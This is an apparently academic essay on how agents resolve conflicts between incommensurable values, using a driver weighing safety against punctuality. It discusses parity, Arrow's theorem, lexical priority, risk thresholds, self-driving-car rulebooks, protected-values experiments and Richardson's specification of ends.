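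The dispute matters less for explaining the driver's speed than for justifying it. If one trip is better but she does not know which, that fact cannot affect how fast she drives. If "better" is vague, her exchange rate is a range instead of a number. If the trips are incomparable, there is no exchange rate. In all three cases, something other than an exact exchange rate has to explain the speed she chooses when the slower trip takes 20 minutes.

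### A fourth relation

The small-improvement argument establishes incomparability only if better, worse and equal are the only ways two things can compare. Chang proposes a fourth, being on a par. Her example is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was the more creative. Neither seems more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative either, because a slightly more creative Mozart would still not clearly be more creative than Michelangelo. Yet it seems wrong to say that they can't be compared at all.

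To show that they can, she imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a hopeless one called Talentlessi, each a little worse than the last in one respect. Mozart was plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. She argues that a small change in one respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so every sculptor back up the line, including Michelangelo, must also be comparable with Mozart. Since neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is better and they are not equal, they must stand in some other relation.

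This reasoning resembles an ancient puzzle about baldness. One hair never makes the difference between bald and not bald, so adding hairs one at a time seems to prove that a man with a full head of hair is bald. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) asks whether Chang's line of sculptors is the same kind of puzzle. If it is, the argument shows only that "comparable" has no sharp boundary. Chang saw the resemblance and denies that her argument depends on vagueness, but the objection has kept parity controversial.

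Another account of parity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Wlodek Rabinowicz, is based on preferences. On this account, one option is better than another if reason requires people to prefer it, and two options are on a par if reason permits a preference either way. Two sensible drivers with the same information could then prefer different speeds without either making a mistake.

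Parity is a problem for the common scale because any two numbers are equal or one is larger. An agent that gives each trip a single number can therefore represent "better", "worse" and "equal", but not "on a par". But parity does not determine which speed the driver will choose. According to Chang, the driver settles that by an act of will, an idea that belongs to the view about commitment.

### Values without names

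Chang also argues, in *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being*, that when a conflict between two values can be resolved rationally, both are parts of a more comprehensive value. This value, which often has no name, determines how much each counts. Her claim seems to point back towards a shared scale.

Chang's first argument is an analogy. A department is choosing between Aye, who is very original but knows little history, and Bea, who is unoriginal but slightly more sensitive to history. It should choose Aye, because originality and historical sensitivity are both parts of philosophical talent, and Aye has more of it. In the second case, a runner who is leading a marathon sees a stranger drowning in a pond. She should stop to help, even though she will lose the race. No ordinary word covers both saving a life and winning a race, but Chang sees no relevant difference between the cases. If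 philosophical talent determines whom the department should choose, something similar should determine what the runner ought to do.

Her second argument starts from the fact that the same values can have different weights in different choices. A research university choosing between a first-rate philosopher who teaches indifferently and a first-rate teacher who is a passable philosopher should choose the philosopher, while a teaching college should choose the teacher. Chang thinks the circumstances can't fix these weights on their own, because they don't determine their own effect. For example, great distance usually weakens the duty to help someone in danger, but if what matters in the choice is saintliness, helping a distant stranger counts for more. The values and the distance are the same in both cases, so something else has to explain the difference.

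Chang argues that a bare list of weights would not be enough, because people can disagree about whether the weights are correct. For example, a department can be wrong about how much originality contributes to philosophical talent. This differs from a beauty contest, where the organisers can stipulate that poise counts for 20 per cent and no further fact makes that figure right or wrong. Chang compares a real value to a jigsaw puzzle whose picture shows why one piece belongs beside another.

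Chang's view directly contradicts that of Walasek and Brown, who took the term "covering value" from her. They say that no overarching value of "academic quality" covers both research and teaching. On Chang's view, if the university can rationally resolve its choice between them, something like academic quality must cover both, whether or not anyone has a word for it.

Her view does not imply a single scale for everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which draws on a distinction of Henry Richardson's, she can be read as holding that some value ranks the options in each resolvable conflict, though that value may differ from conflict to conflict. She also doubts that every pair of values can be combined. She thinks it makes no sense to ask whether the beauty of number theory is greater than the usefulness of a corkscrew. Even where two values do combine, the combined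 value may rank the options without measuring them in units. So we can infer nothing from the rate at which a driver gives up safety for time when rushing a patient to hospital about her rate when driving children to school, unless the same comprehensive value governs both trips.

It is harder to say whether a nameless value explains anything. Chang uses the invented word "prumorality" for whatever matters in a given conflict between morality and self-interest. In her paper on parity, she allows that a covering consideration may be just a list of the things that count. If the driver stays at 60 km/h, one can always say that the slower trip was better with respect to some value that combined safety and punctuality in the right way, but this only restates the judgment that it was better.

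Chang's defence is that values can exist before they have names. A few decades ago sexual harassment had no name, but it was already a definite wrong whose parts included exploitation, condescension and domination. She concedes that nobody has explained what holds the parts of a value together, even for familiar values such as beauty. Her claim also concerns what makes a choice rational, and she says a person may reach the right answer without thinking of the comprehensive value, for example by following authority.

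A nameless value, like a weight, should be used to explain behaviour only if it also predicts choices other than those used to identify it. Philosophical talent passes this test easily. Someone who knows that a committee cares about it can predict that the members will ignore the candidates' looks, and how they will treat a third candidate they have not yet met. Suppose the driver's nameless value is something like being a good driver for somebody else's child. An investigator who had identified it from her speed on dry roads should be able to predict how she will overtake, whether she will answer her phone, and what she will do in rain.

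### An agent with nothing but rankings

Walasek and Brown also conclude that if three units of economy cannot be compared with six units of performance, knowing the units does not help an agent when the two values conflict. The agent might as well know only how the options rank on each value. Magnitudes still help within a single covering value, as with extraversion and conscientiousness in teaching. But combining several rankings into one is a problem economists know from voting, and it has no fully satisfactory solution.

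Suppose the driver has three routes. Route A goes through town, B is the motorway, and C is a pretty country road.

| | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (risk of death) | 1st (1 in 10 million) | 2nd (2 in 10 million) | 3rd (3 in 10 million) |
| Time | 3rd (20 minutes) | 1st (15 minutes) | 2nd (18 minutes) |
| Comfort | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

She decides to go with the majority of her values. A beats B on safety and comfort, and B beats C on safety and time. A should then beat C, but C beats A on time and comfort, so no route is best.

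If she compares the routes two at a time and drops the loser, the result depends on the order of comparison. If she starts with A and B, she keeps A and then drops it for C. If she starts with B and C, she ends with A, and if she starts with C and A, she ends with B. To explain her choice, we would then have to mention the order in which her navigation app listed the routes, as well as her values. She could also lose money. If she would pay a few cents to switch from A to C, from C to B and from B to A, she could pay three times and end up back at A. Walasek and Brown cite a review that found little evidence that such incoherence harms people in practice.

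The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majorities. He was asking how a society could combine its members' rankings, but the proof works equally well with one person's values in place of the voters. When there are at least three options, no rule for combining the rankings of two or more values can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives an answer for every possible combination of rankings.
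- Its answer is a complete and consistent order, so that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If every value ranks one option above another, so does the overall order.
- The overall order of two options depends only on how the values rank those two.
- No single value always gets its way, whatever the others favour.

The majority rule meets every requirement except a consistent order. Other rules break different requirements. Adding up each route's ranks always gives the driver a consistent order, though here all three routes score 6 and tie. But it breaks the condition that the order of two options depends only on those two. Walasek and Brown show this with three apartments ranked on seven attributes, where a lower total is better. The totals are 13, 14 and 15, so the first apartment wins. Once somebody else rents the second, the third beats the first on four of the seven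 attributes, so it now has the lower total. An agent using this rule would reverse its preference because an option it was not going to take had disappeared.

Arrow's theorem shows that no acceptable rule avoids inconsistency for every set of rankings. This is weaker than Walasek and Brown's claim that inconsistency is an inevitable consequence of incommensurability, because some sets of rankings cause no inconsistency. If comfort had ranked the routes C, B, A, for example, the motorway would have beaten both others. With three routes, the majority rule is consistent whenever there is one route that no value ranks last, but in the table each route comes last once. An agent that decides by one covering value at a time also avoids inconsistency as long as the covering value stays the same.

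More information would remove the problem only if it gave the driver a common scale again. The earlier rate of 3 minutes per 1 in 10 million of risk does this, making A equivalent to 23 minutes, B to 21 and C to 27 on the table's risks and times. Comfort could change which route is best if it were worth enough minutes, but it could not produce a cycle, because each route would have one total. Knowing that C is three minutes slower than B and adds 1 in 10 million to the risk would not help her if she had no way to weigh minutes against risk.

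Without a scale, she can still get a consistent order from every set of rankings if she gives up the last condition and lets safety decide whenever one route is safer than the other. She then takes the town road every time, however much the motorway would save. But Walasek and Brown concede that if the values are incommensurable, no higher value can have put safety first, so the priority must have come from somewhere else.

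## The view that values set priorities and limits

A driver who takes the safer route whenever there is one can choose without setting an exchange rate between safety and her other goals. *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities* makes the more general point that an agent's choice does not show that it reduced its goals to a single utility, because another mechanism could have produced the choice. Priorities and limits are two such mechanisms. A priority determines which value the agent considers first, and a limit rules out options before the agent compares them.

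### Strict priority

Under lexical priority, a lower value counts only when the higher ones are tied. Dictionaries work this way, since the second letter of a word matters only among words that share the first. If $r$ is the risk of a trip and $t$ its travel time, a driver who puts safety first prefers trip $x$ to trip $y$ when

$$r(x) < r(y), \quad \text{or} \quad r(x) = r(y) \ \text{and} \ t(x) < t(y).$$

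She therefore drives at 60 km/h instead of 80, because a risk of 1 in 10 million is lower than a risk of 3 in 10 million. But suppose she could also drive at 40 km/h, which takes 30 minutes and carries a risk of 0.5 in 10 million (another invented figure). She would then drive at 40 and arrive at 9.13. If she also considered staying at home, she would do that, because her risk of dying on the road would be zero. Her goal of arriving by nine has no influence, because it would matter only between trips with exactly the same risk, and two trips almost never have that.

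Hardly anyone drives like this. A natural fix is to ignore small differences in risk, but this can make her preferences circular. Suppose she ignores any difference below 2 in 10 million and has three trips to choose from, with risks of 1, 2.5 and 4 in 10 million and times of 20, 17 and 15 minutes. She prefers the second to the first, and the third to the second, because each is faster and the difference in risk is too small to count. Yet she prefers the first to the third, because a difference of 3 in 10 million does count. Sorting risks into fixed bands would prevent the circle, but then a tiny difference in risk between two trips on either side of a boundary would outweigh any saving in time.

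Strict priority can also be hard to tell from a very large weight. If the driver measures risk in whole units of 1 in 10 million and no trip takes more than an hour, any exchange rate above 60 minutes per unit gives the same choices as strict priority. The two lead to different choices only when she can distinguish much smaller risks.

### A limit on risk

A threshold is a level of one value that an option must meet before other values are considered. For example, a driver who sets a limit on risk takes the fastest trip that stays within that limit.

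| | Stay at home | 40 km/h | 60 km/h | 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk (in 10 million) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Travel time | never arrives | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Strict priority for safety | **choice** | | | |
| Limit of 2 in 10 million | within limit | within limit | **choice** | over limit |
| Limit of 5 in 10 million | within limit | within limit | within limit | **choice** |

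The limit keeps her from choosing safer and safer trips until she stays home, because extra safety stops counting once a trip is safe enough. The philosopher James Griffin called a similar pattern "discontinuity". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, once an agent has enough of one value, any amount of another can outrank any further amount of the first.

But a limit of 2 gives 60 km/h and a limit of 5 gives 80, so the choice of limit still settles the trade-off between time and risk. If the driver chose 2 because a lower figure would make her late too often, she compared minutes with risk when she set the limit. At the weighted calculation's rate of 3 minutes per 1 in 10 million, saving five minutes justifies about 1.7 in 10 million of extra risk. A limit of roughly 2.7 would then give the same result as her weighing on an ordinary morning, without the arithmetic. She may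 instead have taken the limit from her driving instructor and never compared anything. In that case the limit explains her speed, but if anyone weighed time against risk, it was someone else.

Whatever its origin, a limit predicts different choices from a fixed exchange rate. A driver might choose between a trip with a risk of 1 in 10 million and a faster, riskier one. If the driver's limit is 2 in 10 million, he will accept a risk of 1.9 in 10 million to save ten seconds but refuse a risk of 2.1 in 10 million to save an hour. A driver who accepts each additional 1 in 10 million of risk only if it saves at least 3 minutes will refuse the first trade and accept the second.

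Whether a drive is within the limit also depends on what counts as one trip. The drive at 80 km/h breaks a limit of 2, but if she stops for petrol halfway and counts the drive as two trips, each carries a risk of 1.5 and is within the limit. A driver who keeps to the limit on 500 trips a year may still run a yearly risk of up to 1 in 10,000.

### Respecting a value and promoting it

Promoting a value means bringing about as much of it as possible, while respecting it means keeping one's own conduct in line with it, even if this brings about less of it overall. A driver who promotes road safety might speed to overtake a drunk driver and slow him down, if this made the road safer overall. A driver who treats "don't speed" as a constraint would not speed even then, because the constraint applies to her own conduct.

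*The Implications of Incommensurability* (*Philosophy*, 2001) argues that an agent with a complex goal cannot rationally follow a strategy of promotion alone. One argument for this uses the example of a driver who wants to keep her passenger unhurt and to arrive on time. If she only promotes her goal, she must choose whichever speed achieves more of it. But if the two parts share no scale, there is no fact about which speed achieves more, because a slower speed is safer and a faster one is more punctual. Giving safety strict priority would settle the choice, but then she would no longer really be pursuing punctuality. If she instead respects a limit on risk and promotes punctuality within it, both parts of her goal affect what she does.

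The argument depends on the premise that the parts share no scale, which Sripada would reject. Even if the premise is true, promotion still favours leaving at 8.35, which is better for both parts. Where promotion gives no answer, the driver could just pick a speed, and it isn't obvious why that would be irrational. The case against picking is stronger over a series of choices. If she picks the quiet road for safety, then changes her mind halfway and turns back to the motorway, she ends up later, and at more risk, than if she had taken the motorway from the start. Respecting a limit would have prevented this, but so would resolving to stick with her first choice. So the argument shows that such an agent needs something besides promotion, but not that it has to be respect. Constraints can also clash, for example if she has promised her passenger both to stay below 60 and to arrive by nine.

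The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis makes a related distinction for machines in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026). Invariant goals, such as avoiding collisions or keeping a bank account in credit, must hold at all times. Transient goals, such as parking the car or charging the battery to 80 per cent, are pursued until the agent reaches or abandons them. He thinks an agent needs transient goals to make progress and invariant goals to prevent harm. But he also asks for failure rates of around 1 in 100 million per hour in safety-critical tasks, so in practice someone has to choose how often even an invariant goal may fail.

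### Arguments ranked by their values

An order of priority matters only when values conflict. *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, 2019) defines values as conflicting when an action in a given state promotes one and demotes another.

Value-based argumentation uses the same vocabulary to choose between plans. Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022), in *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, illustrate their version with a robot that has to reach a pharmacy. It ranks safety above staying in good condition, and good condition above the neighbour's privacy. It has three plans:

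- Cut through the neighbour's garden, which demotes privacy.
- Take the normal path, which promotes privacy, and cross the road away from the crosswalk, which demotes safety.
- Take the normal path, use the crosswalk, which promotes safety, and then step into water, which demotes good condition.

Every value a plan promotes yields an argument for the plan, and every value it demotes yields an argument against it. Arguments for different plans attack each other, and so do arguments for and against the same plan. An attack fails if the attacking argument rests on a less important value than its target does. If the values are equally important, both attacks succeed.

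The argument from good condition opposes the third plan and defeats the argument from privacy, which supports it. But the argument from safety also supports the plan and defeats the argument from good condition, and no argument defeats the argument from safety. In formal argumentation, an argument usually stands if other standing arguments defeat everything that defeats it. By that rule, the robot takes the third plan and gets wet. It uses no weights and doesn't need to combine its values into an overall ranking of plans. Luo and colleagues want to avoid combining values this way because they think no method for doing so is ultimately correct.

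The method still depends on amounts, however. Suppose driving at 60 km/h promotes safety and demotes punctuality, and driving at 80 does the opposite. If safety ranks higher, the driver chooses 60. If 40 km/h also promotes safety, the arguments from safety for 40 and for 60 defeat each other, and the method does not decide between them. Because somebody labelled both speeds "promotes safety", the driver is not pushed to keep slowing down and finally stay at home. The label acts as a risk limit, and whoever assigns it has to decide how safe is safe enough.

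### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars, define a rule as a function that gives every possible course of events a number, zero or higher, for how badly it violates the rule. A speed-limit rule could measure how long the car spends above 45 km/h, and a rule against harming people could measure the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to human bodies. No outcome is completely ruled out, so if every option is bad, the car takes the least bad one.

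A rulebook is a finite set of such rules with an order of priority that may have gaps. One course of events $x$ is at least as good as another, $y$, if

$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is a higher rule } r' \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

Option $x$ may do worse on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. When the order of importance has no gaps or ties, this is lexical priority.

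The gaps matter when, for example, a stationary obstacle blocks part of the lane. The car can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or swing out across the lane boundary, narrowly or widely. The top rule is not to get stuck, and the bottom rule is to keep the path short. A rule to stay in lane and a rule to leave a certain clearance rank between them, with neither above the other. Stopping is then the worst option, and the narrow swing is better than the wide one because it is shorter. But the rules don't determine whether squeezing past is better or worse than swinging out. Censi and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a regulator can leave open what it does not care about. The car still has to do something, so the developers add priorities until the order is complete. If lane keeping ranks higher, the car squeezes past, and if clearance ranks higher, it swings out.

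Developers can also merge two rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. In one test, the car had to change lanes near a junction, and the engineers combined a penalty for changing lanes too close to the junction with a penalty for turning sharply. The car's path depended on the relative weight of the two penalties. Rulebooks therefore allow trade-offs between rules of equal rank. Adding priorities, merging equal rules in this way and adding new rules at the bottom provably never reverse a strict preference that the rulebook already contained.

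Another test shows that ranking one goal above another can lead to a faster crash. The engineers gave the planning software false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not brake in time. When all collisions counted alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, which gave it more distance to slow down before the impact. When avoiding collisions that were its own fault took priority over avoiding those that were someone else's, it stayed in its lane and collided at a higher speed with the vehicle that was driving against the traffic. With strict priority, the car would avoid being at fault however much faster the impact was.

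A rulebook can give the driver both a limit and a priority. Suppose the top rule measures how far the risk exceeds 2 in 10 million, the next how many minutes late she is, and the last the risk itself. At 8.43 she drives at 60 km/h, because 80 breaks the top rule and 40 makes her later. If she had left at 8.30, even 40 km/h would get her there by nine, so she would follow the last rule and drive at 40. If she is already on the road when ice multiplies every risk by ten, all three speeds break the limit. A limit alone would not settle her speed, but under the rulebook she drives at 40, which exceeds the limit by the least.

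The nuTonomy cars used about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, down to "do not scare farm animals", in around a dozen groups. They put human safety at the top and considered the order of the other groups open to discussion.

### Values that people refuse to trade

Many people say that some of their values are absolute constraints. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) call a value protected if people resist trading it for others, especially for money. They suggest that such values come from rules about actions, so people object to taking part in the trade as well as to its results. In five studies, subjects answered questions about several values or stated how much they would pay to prevent a harmful action. When subjects were less willing to trade a value, they also tended to ignore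 the amount of harm, feel a moral obligation, care particularly about their own involvement, get angry at the thought of a trade and deny that one was necessary. This held even when subjects had no way to tell the experimenters which value they had in mind, so they were not merely showing off their commitment.

In work from 2000, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied how people react to proposals to exchange sacred values for money. As Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues describe the work, a sacred value is one that a community treats as infinitely significant, which forbids even comparing it with ordinary goods. Participants who read the proposals responded with moral outrage and with "moral cleansing", meaning they tried to reaffirm their own moral standing. They saw the trade as taboo, and even considering a price as a kind of violation.

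If protected values are constraints on action, people who hold them should object more to causing a harm than to allowing an equal one. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found this in three experiments. But Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that protected values were associated with a preference for acting in environmental scenarios. At least some protected values therefore seem to be duties to act.

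Baron and Leshner (2000) tested most directly whether the refusals are absolute, in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*. In one experiment, 63 people said whether harms such as causing the extinction of a fish species could ever be acceptable. Some then had to imagine a benefit that would justify the harm. Among people who did this for half of the items, the share of values they called protected fell from 48 to 34 per cent on those items and stayed at about 46 per cent on the rest. Thinking of exceptions had an effect, but most of the protected values remained, and in a similar experiment with 46 people the overall decline was too small to be statistically reliable.

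People had surprisingly little trouble with conflicts between two protected values. Fifty-two people imagined being president and having to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief or the protection of endangered species. The 32 who faced both kinds of conflict often enough to compare put one programme first in 53 per cent of conflicts between protected values and 57 per cent of conflicts between ordinary ones. But they were about twice as likely to claim that the choice could always be avoided when the values were protected as when they were ordinary.

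Low probabilities weakened the refusals further. In another experiment, 49 people acted as officials who had to approve or reject a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from stomach aches to deaths and extinctions, and the benefits ranged from higher profits for farmers to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. The table shows the share of cases in which people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain. A case counts as involving a protected value if the person had said the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or unacceptable even then.

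| Chance of harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

People with an absolute rule against the harm should have rejected the wheat on every line. Baron and Leshner suspected that participants might be treating very small chances as zero, so they ran a further experiment with 52 people that also varied the number of harms from 1 to 125. The number of harms also affected people's choices, about as much for protected values as for other values. People with protected values accepted a 1 in 10 million chance of a single harm more than half the time. The driver's extra risk of 2 in 10 million is close to that level.

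The way a choice is presented also affects how people decide. Bartels (2008) found that moral rules influenced people's approval of harmful decisions when they judged one option alone, while total harm mattered when they judged both options side by side. *The price of not putting a price on love* (2016) reports that people avoided trade-offs between money and something for a loved one, but reasoned about costs more readily when either the money or the loved one was removed from the choice. Tanner and Medin found that describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses affected people with few strong protected values, but not people with strong ones.

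These results count against strict priority for most people, but they don't show that people weigh values on a common scale. The steady decline in the table could come from weighing, but it would also appear if each person had a fixed limit and the limits differed, with some people stopping at 1 in 10 million and others at 1 in 1,000. As with the pregnant woman in Baron's example, only one person's answers over many closely spaced risks and benefits could distinguish weighing from a fixed limit. The subjects were also mostly students answering hypothetical questions, and Baron and Leshner say that their results do not help to predict behaviour.

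## The view that deliberation and commitment settle the conflict

Several philosophers think that people's values are often too vague to decide a conflict, and that people partly settle what their values require while choosing. They think accounts based on weights, covering values or limits are incomplete, because these all explain the driver's speed by something she had already settled when she got into the car.

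Aristotle seems to have denied that we deliberate about ends, meaning goals and anything else we pursue for its own sake. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he wrote that we deliberate only about what contributes to our ends, so a doctor considers how to heal and never whether to. Aurel Kolnai's 1962 paper "Deliberation Is of Ends" takes the opposite view. David Wiggins, writing in the 1970s, thought that readers had misunderstood Aristotle. Something can contribute to an end as an instrument, as a cloak helps someone keep warm, or as a constituent, meaning that its existence is part of achieving the end. For example, telling someone that you are running late is part of treating them considerately, so a person who works this out has learned something about her end as well as how to reach it.

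### Making a goal more precise

In *Specifying ends*, Richardson (1994) describes a way of reasoning about ends that he calls specification. It relies on the idea that the norms people start with are not "absolute", so they need not apply to every possible act. It differs both from deducing an action from a rule and from looking for means to a fixed end.

*Combining value of information analysis and ethical argumentation in decisions on participation* illustrates the first steps with one of Richardson's own cases, in which the parents of a severely malformed newborn want doctors to let the child die by withholding food and water. The doctors first acknowledge that they seem to face a dilemma, then identify the commitments that produce it: that it is wrong to kill innocent people, that one should respect parents' reasonable choices about their children, and that one should act in the best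 interests of people in one's care. Each commitment begins with "generally speaking", which leaves room to make it more precise.

The driver's conflict is easier. Suppose she is a physiotherapist and her nine o'clock appointment is with a patient. She could reason as follows:

1. She recognises that she cannot both stay at 60 km/h and arrive by nine.
2. She identifies the two demands that conflict, "take care of the passenger" and "be on time", and reads each as holding generally speaking.
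3. She asks what being on time requires of her this morning. "Be on time" becomes "do not keep the patient waiting without warning".
4. She checks the new demand against the old one, and against the other things she cares about.
5. She looks at her options again. The passenger phones the patient to say they will be there at about five past nine, and the driver stays at 60 km/h.

She never decides how many minutes make up for how much risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) describes the competing considerations as "not so much compared as transformed".

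The fourth step is the difficult one. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (Furlan 2024) sets out three conditions that Richardson places on it. Anything that fully satisfies the new norm must also fully satisfy the old one. The change must add substance, such as when, how or to whom something is done, not just an exception. And what it adds must be relevant.

If "be on time" meant "arrive by nine", the driver's new norm fails the first condition. She avoids keeping the patient waiting without warning by phoning ahead and arriving at 9.03, but she is still late, so she has replaced her goal with an easier one. The new norm counts as a specification only if her original goal was vaguer, such as respecting the patient's time, which could mean either arriving by nine or giving warning.

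Whether a phone call gives a late driver what she wanted depends on why she wanted to be on time. In *Practical Conflicts*, a review of the essay collection of the same title, Dye reports that Richardson describes desires by their "place" among a person's ends as well as by their object and strength. Two drivers may want equally strongly to arrive by nine, one for the patient's sake and the other because she is proud of never having been late. A call may give the first driver most of what she wanted, but it does nothing for the second. A theory based only on the strength of their desires would miss this difference.

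### Whether specification hides a weighing

The driver could also have made her other demand more precise. If the legal limit on the road is 80 km/h, "take care of the passenger" could become "stay within the limit and make sure the passenger wears a seat belt". This also removes the conflict, but then she drives at 80 km/h and nobody phones the patient.

Richardson argues that the better specification is the one that fits best with all of a person's ends. His dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, develops this idea from Aristotle's account of practical wisdom, and argues that a trained perception of the situation brings the relevant ends to mind. Suppose the driver asks her own patients to ring when they are running late, and thinks the limit on this road is too high. Giving warning then fits the rest of what she cares about, but driving at the limit does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia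 of Philosophy contrasts this approach with the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's assumption that only a more general and better supported principle can rationally resolve a conflict between two others. If considerations can support one another, as the parts of a coherent view do, no such principle is necessary.

Furlan doubts that this avoids weighing. Something has to explain why the driver qualified punctuality and left safety alone, and if the explanation is that safety matters more to her, then a priority or a weight settled the conflict. An example in *Compassionate Principlism*, taken from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, supports the same doubt. A physician has promised to take her son to the library, but a patient needs her to stay late. She asks how urgently her son needs to go, whether they could go later and whether a colleague could take the case. Her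 reasoning closely resembles the driver's, and Beauchamp and Childress call it balancing.

The phone call fits both descriptions, because a driver who weighed everything on one scale would also choose it. A call takes almost no effort and makes lateness less bad. The two descriptions lead to different behaviour if roadworks then add another ten minutes. If the driver now cares only about giving warning, she has no reason to speed up, because the passenger can ring again. If she is weighing minutes against risk, she should become more willing to drive at 80 as the delay grows, provided that each extra minute makes a late arrival worse even after a warning.

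Specification also works better on some conflicts than on others. In discussions of vaccine distribution, "equality" can mean equal spending per person, equal access for equal need or equal health, among other things, and *On value compatibility* notes that only some of these meanings are compatible with the other values at stake. Choosing a compatible meaning can make balancing unnecessary. *Brevi riflessioni sullo specificazionismo morale, e i suoi limiti* (2025) finds the method useful for clearing up apparent tensions but less effective in hard cases. The newborn is a hard case because any clause that lets the parents decide also narrows the norm against killing, and the disagreement is about whether to narrow it. The driver's case would also be hard if her passenger were bleeding badly and she had to choose how fast to drive to hospital, because a phone call could not resolve the conflict.

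To explain behaviour, specification has to predict how people will make their goals precise. An investigator who knew the driver's other ends could try to predict this before she chose. Richardson himself considers the objection that people do not in practice deliberate as far as an ultimate end. The driver does not need to go that far, but at 8.43 she may not deliberate about her ends at all.

### Valuing as a policy

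She could also have done this thinking months ago. The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that to value something is to have a policy about what to count as a reason when deliberating. He defines a self-governing policy as one of treating a desire as providing a goal that justifies action (quoted in Chang, *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*).

Suppose the driver hates the embarrassment of arriving late. She can't stop wanting to avoid it, but she can adopt a policy of giving that desire no weight when she has a passenger. Unlike the rule "never above 60 with a passenger", this policy doesn't limit her speed, so she may still decide to hurry if the passenger is in severe pain.

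A supporter of the common scale can accept all this and say that the policy sets one of the weights to zero. Bratman's account also explains where that weight came from and why it stays the same while her feelings vary. Policies are a kind of intention, and people don't normally reconsider their intentions every time a desire gets stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this two-level picture still gives a kind of primacy to raw desires, which remain unchanged beneath the policy. Richardson's driver, by contrast, comes to want something different.

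A policy is useful for explaining behaviour because it exists before the choice and lets us predict a pattern. The driver's speed, for example, should not depend on how embarrassing it would be to arrive late, but may depend on the patient's pain. Bad policies could also help explain what people do, even though Chang concludes that they don't determine what a person really has reason to do. Her example is that someone might treat a desire to take advantage of others as a good reason to lie, cheat and steal.

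### Choosing while the conflict remains

Isaac Levi, a philosopher who worked on decision theory, thought people can choose rationally without resolving the conflict. They may judge their options by several standards and have no view about which should take priority. Suppose the driver considers a third speed, 65 km/h, and scores all three speeds by each of her two values. The scores are invented.

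| | 60 km/h | 65 km/h | 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 9.03 | just after 9.01 | 8.58 |
| Score by safety | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Score by punctuality | 0 | 3 | 10 |

No other speed beats 65 on both standards, so a theory that excludes an option only when another is strictly preferred to it, all standards considered, leaves all three speeds open. Dye explains that Levi replaces this test, which he calls V-maximality, with a stricter one, V-admissibility, which requires an option to be best by at least one of the standards. 60 is best for safety and 80 is best for punctuality, but 65 is best for neither, so Levi's test excludes it. A compromise between the standards would not make 65 best either. With equal weights, the averages for 60, 65 and 80 are 5, 4.5 and 5, and unequal weights favor one of the other two speeds.

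The test predicts that people in this position will not settle for a compromise that is second-best by every standard. Drivers who regularly drove at 65 in such a case would be evidence against it, unless they had some further standard by which 65 was best.

Levi also rejects the idea that choices reveal preferences. If the driver does 80 on Monday and 60 on Tuesday, her weights need not have changed, since both speeds were admissible on both days and she may have had no settled weights on either day. An economist who inferred from Monday's drive that her time was worth more than $31.20 an hour would be mistaken. The drawback is that V-admissibility narrows the list to two speeds without explaining which one she chooses.

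### When reasons run out

Raz and Chang both give the will a role in this last step. They start from cases where a person's reasons don't determine what she should do. Chang says that in these cases the reasons have "run out".

She discusses Raz's example of someone choosing between a banana, which contains a lot of potassium, and a pear, which contains a lot of vitamin C. His reasons make both fruits eligible, but there is no truth about which he has more reason to eat. He can still settle on the banana by willing to have it, and he then normally takes it.

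Chang objects that if willing the banana gives the chooser no more reason to take it, Raz has only described what causes the choice. If it does give more reason, the potassium seems to count twice, and the vitamin C could just as well have counted twice. She also considers the suggestion that willing an option adds weight to the reasons for it. Her counterexample is a choice between betraying a friend and causing a stranger pain, where willing the stranger to suffer may make that option worse. These are objections to Raz's view as an account of what a person has most reason to do. Explaining the driver's speed requires a causal account, but "she willed it" adds very little unless something also explains why she willed 60 and not 80.

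Chang's own view begins with a puzzle. Suppose someone choosing between becoming a philosopher and a trapeze artist has investigated both careers thoroughly and is practically certain that her reasons have run out. It still seems sensible for her to keep deliberating and odd for her to just pick one, although just picking is fine when the reasons for two dinners have run out. Chang denies that the importance of careers explains the difference, since any bearing it has on the choice should already be among her reasons.

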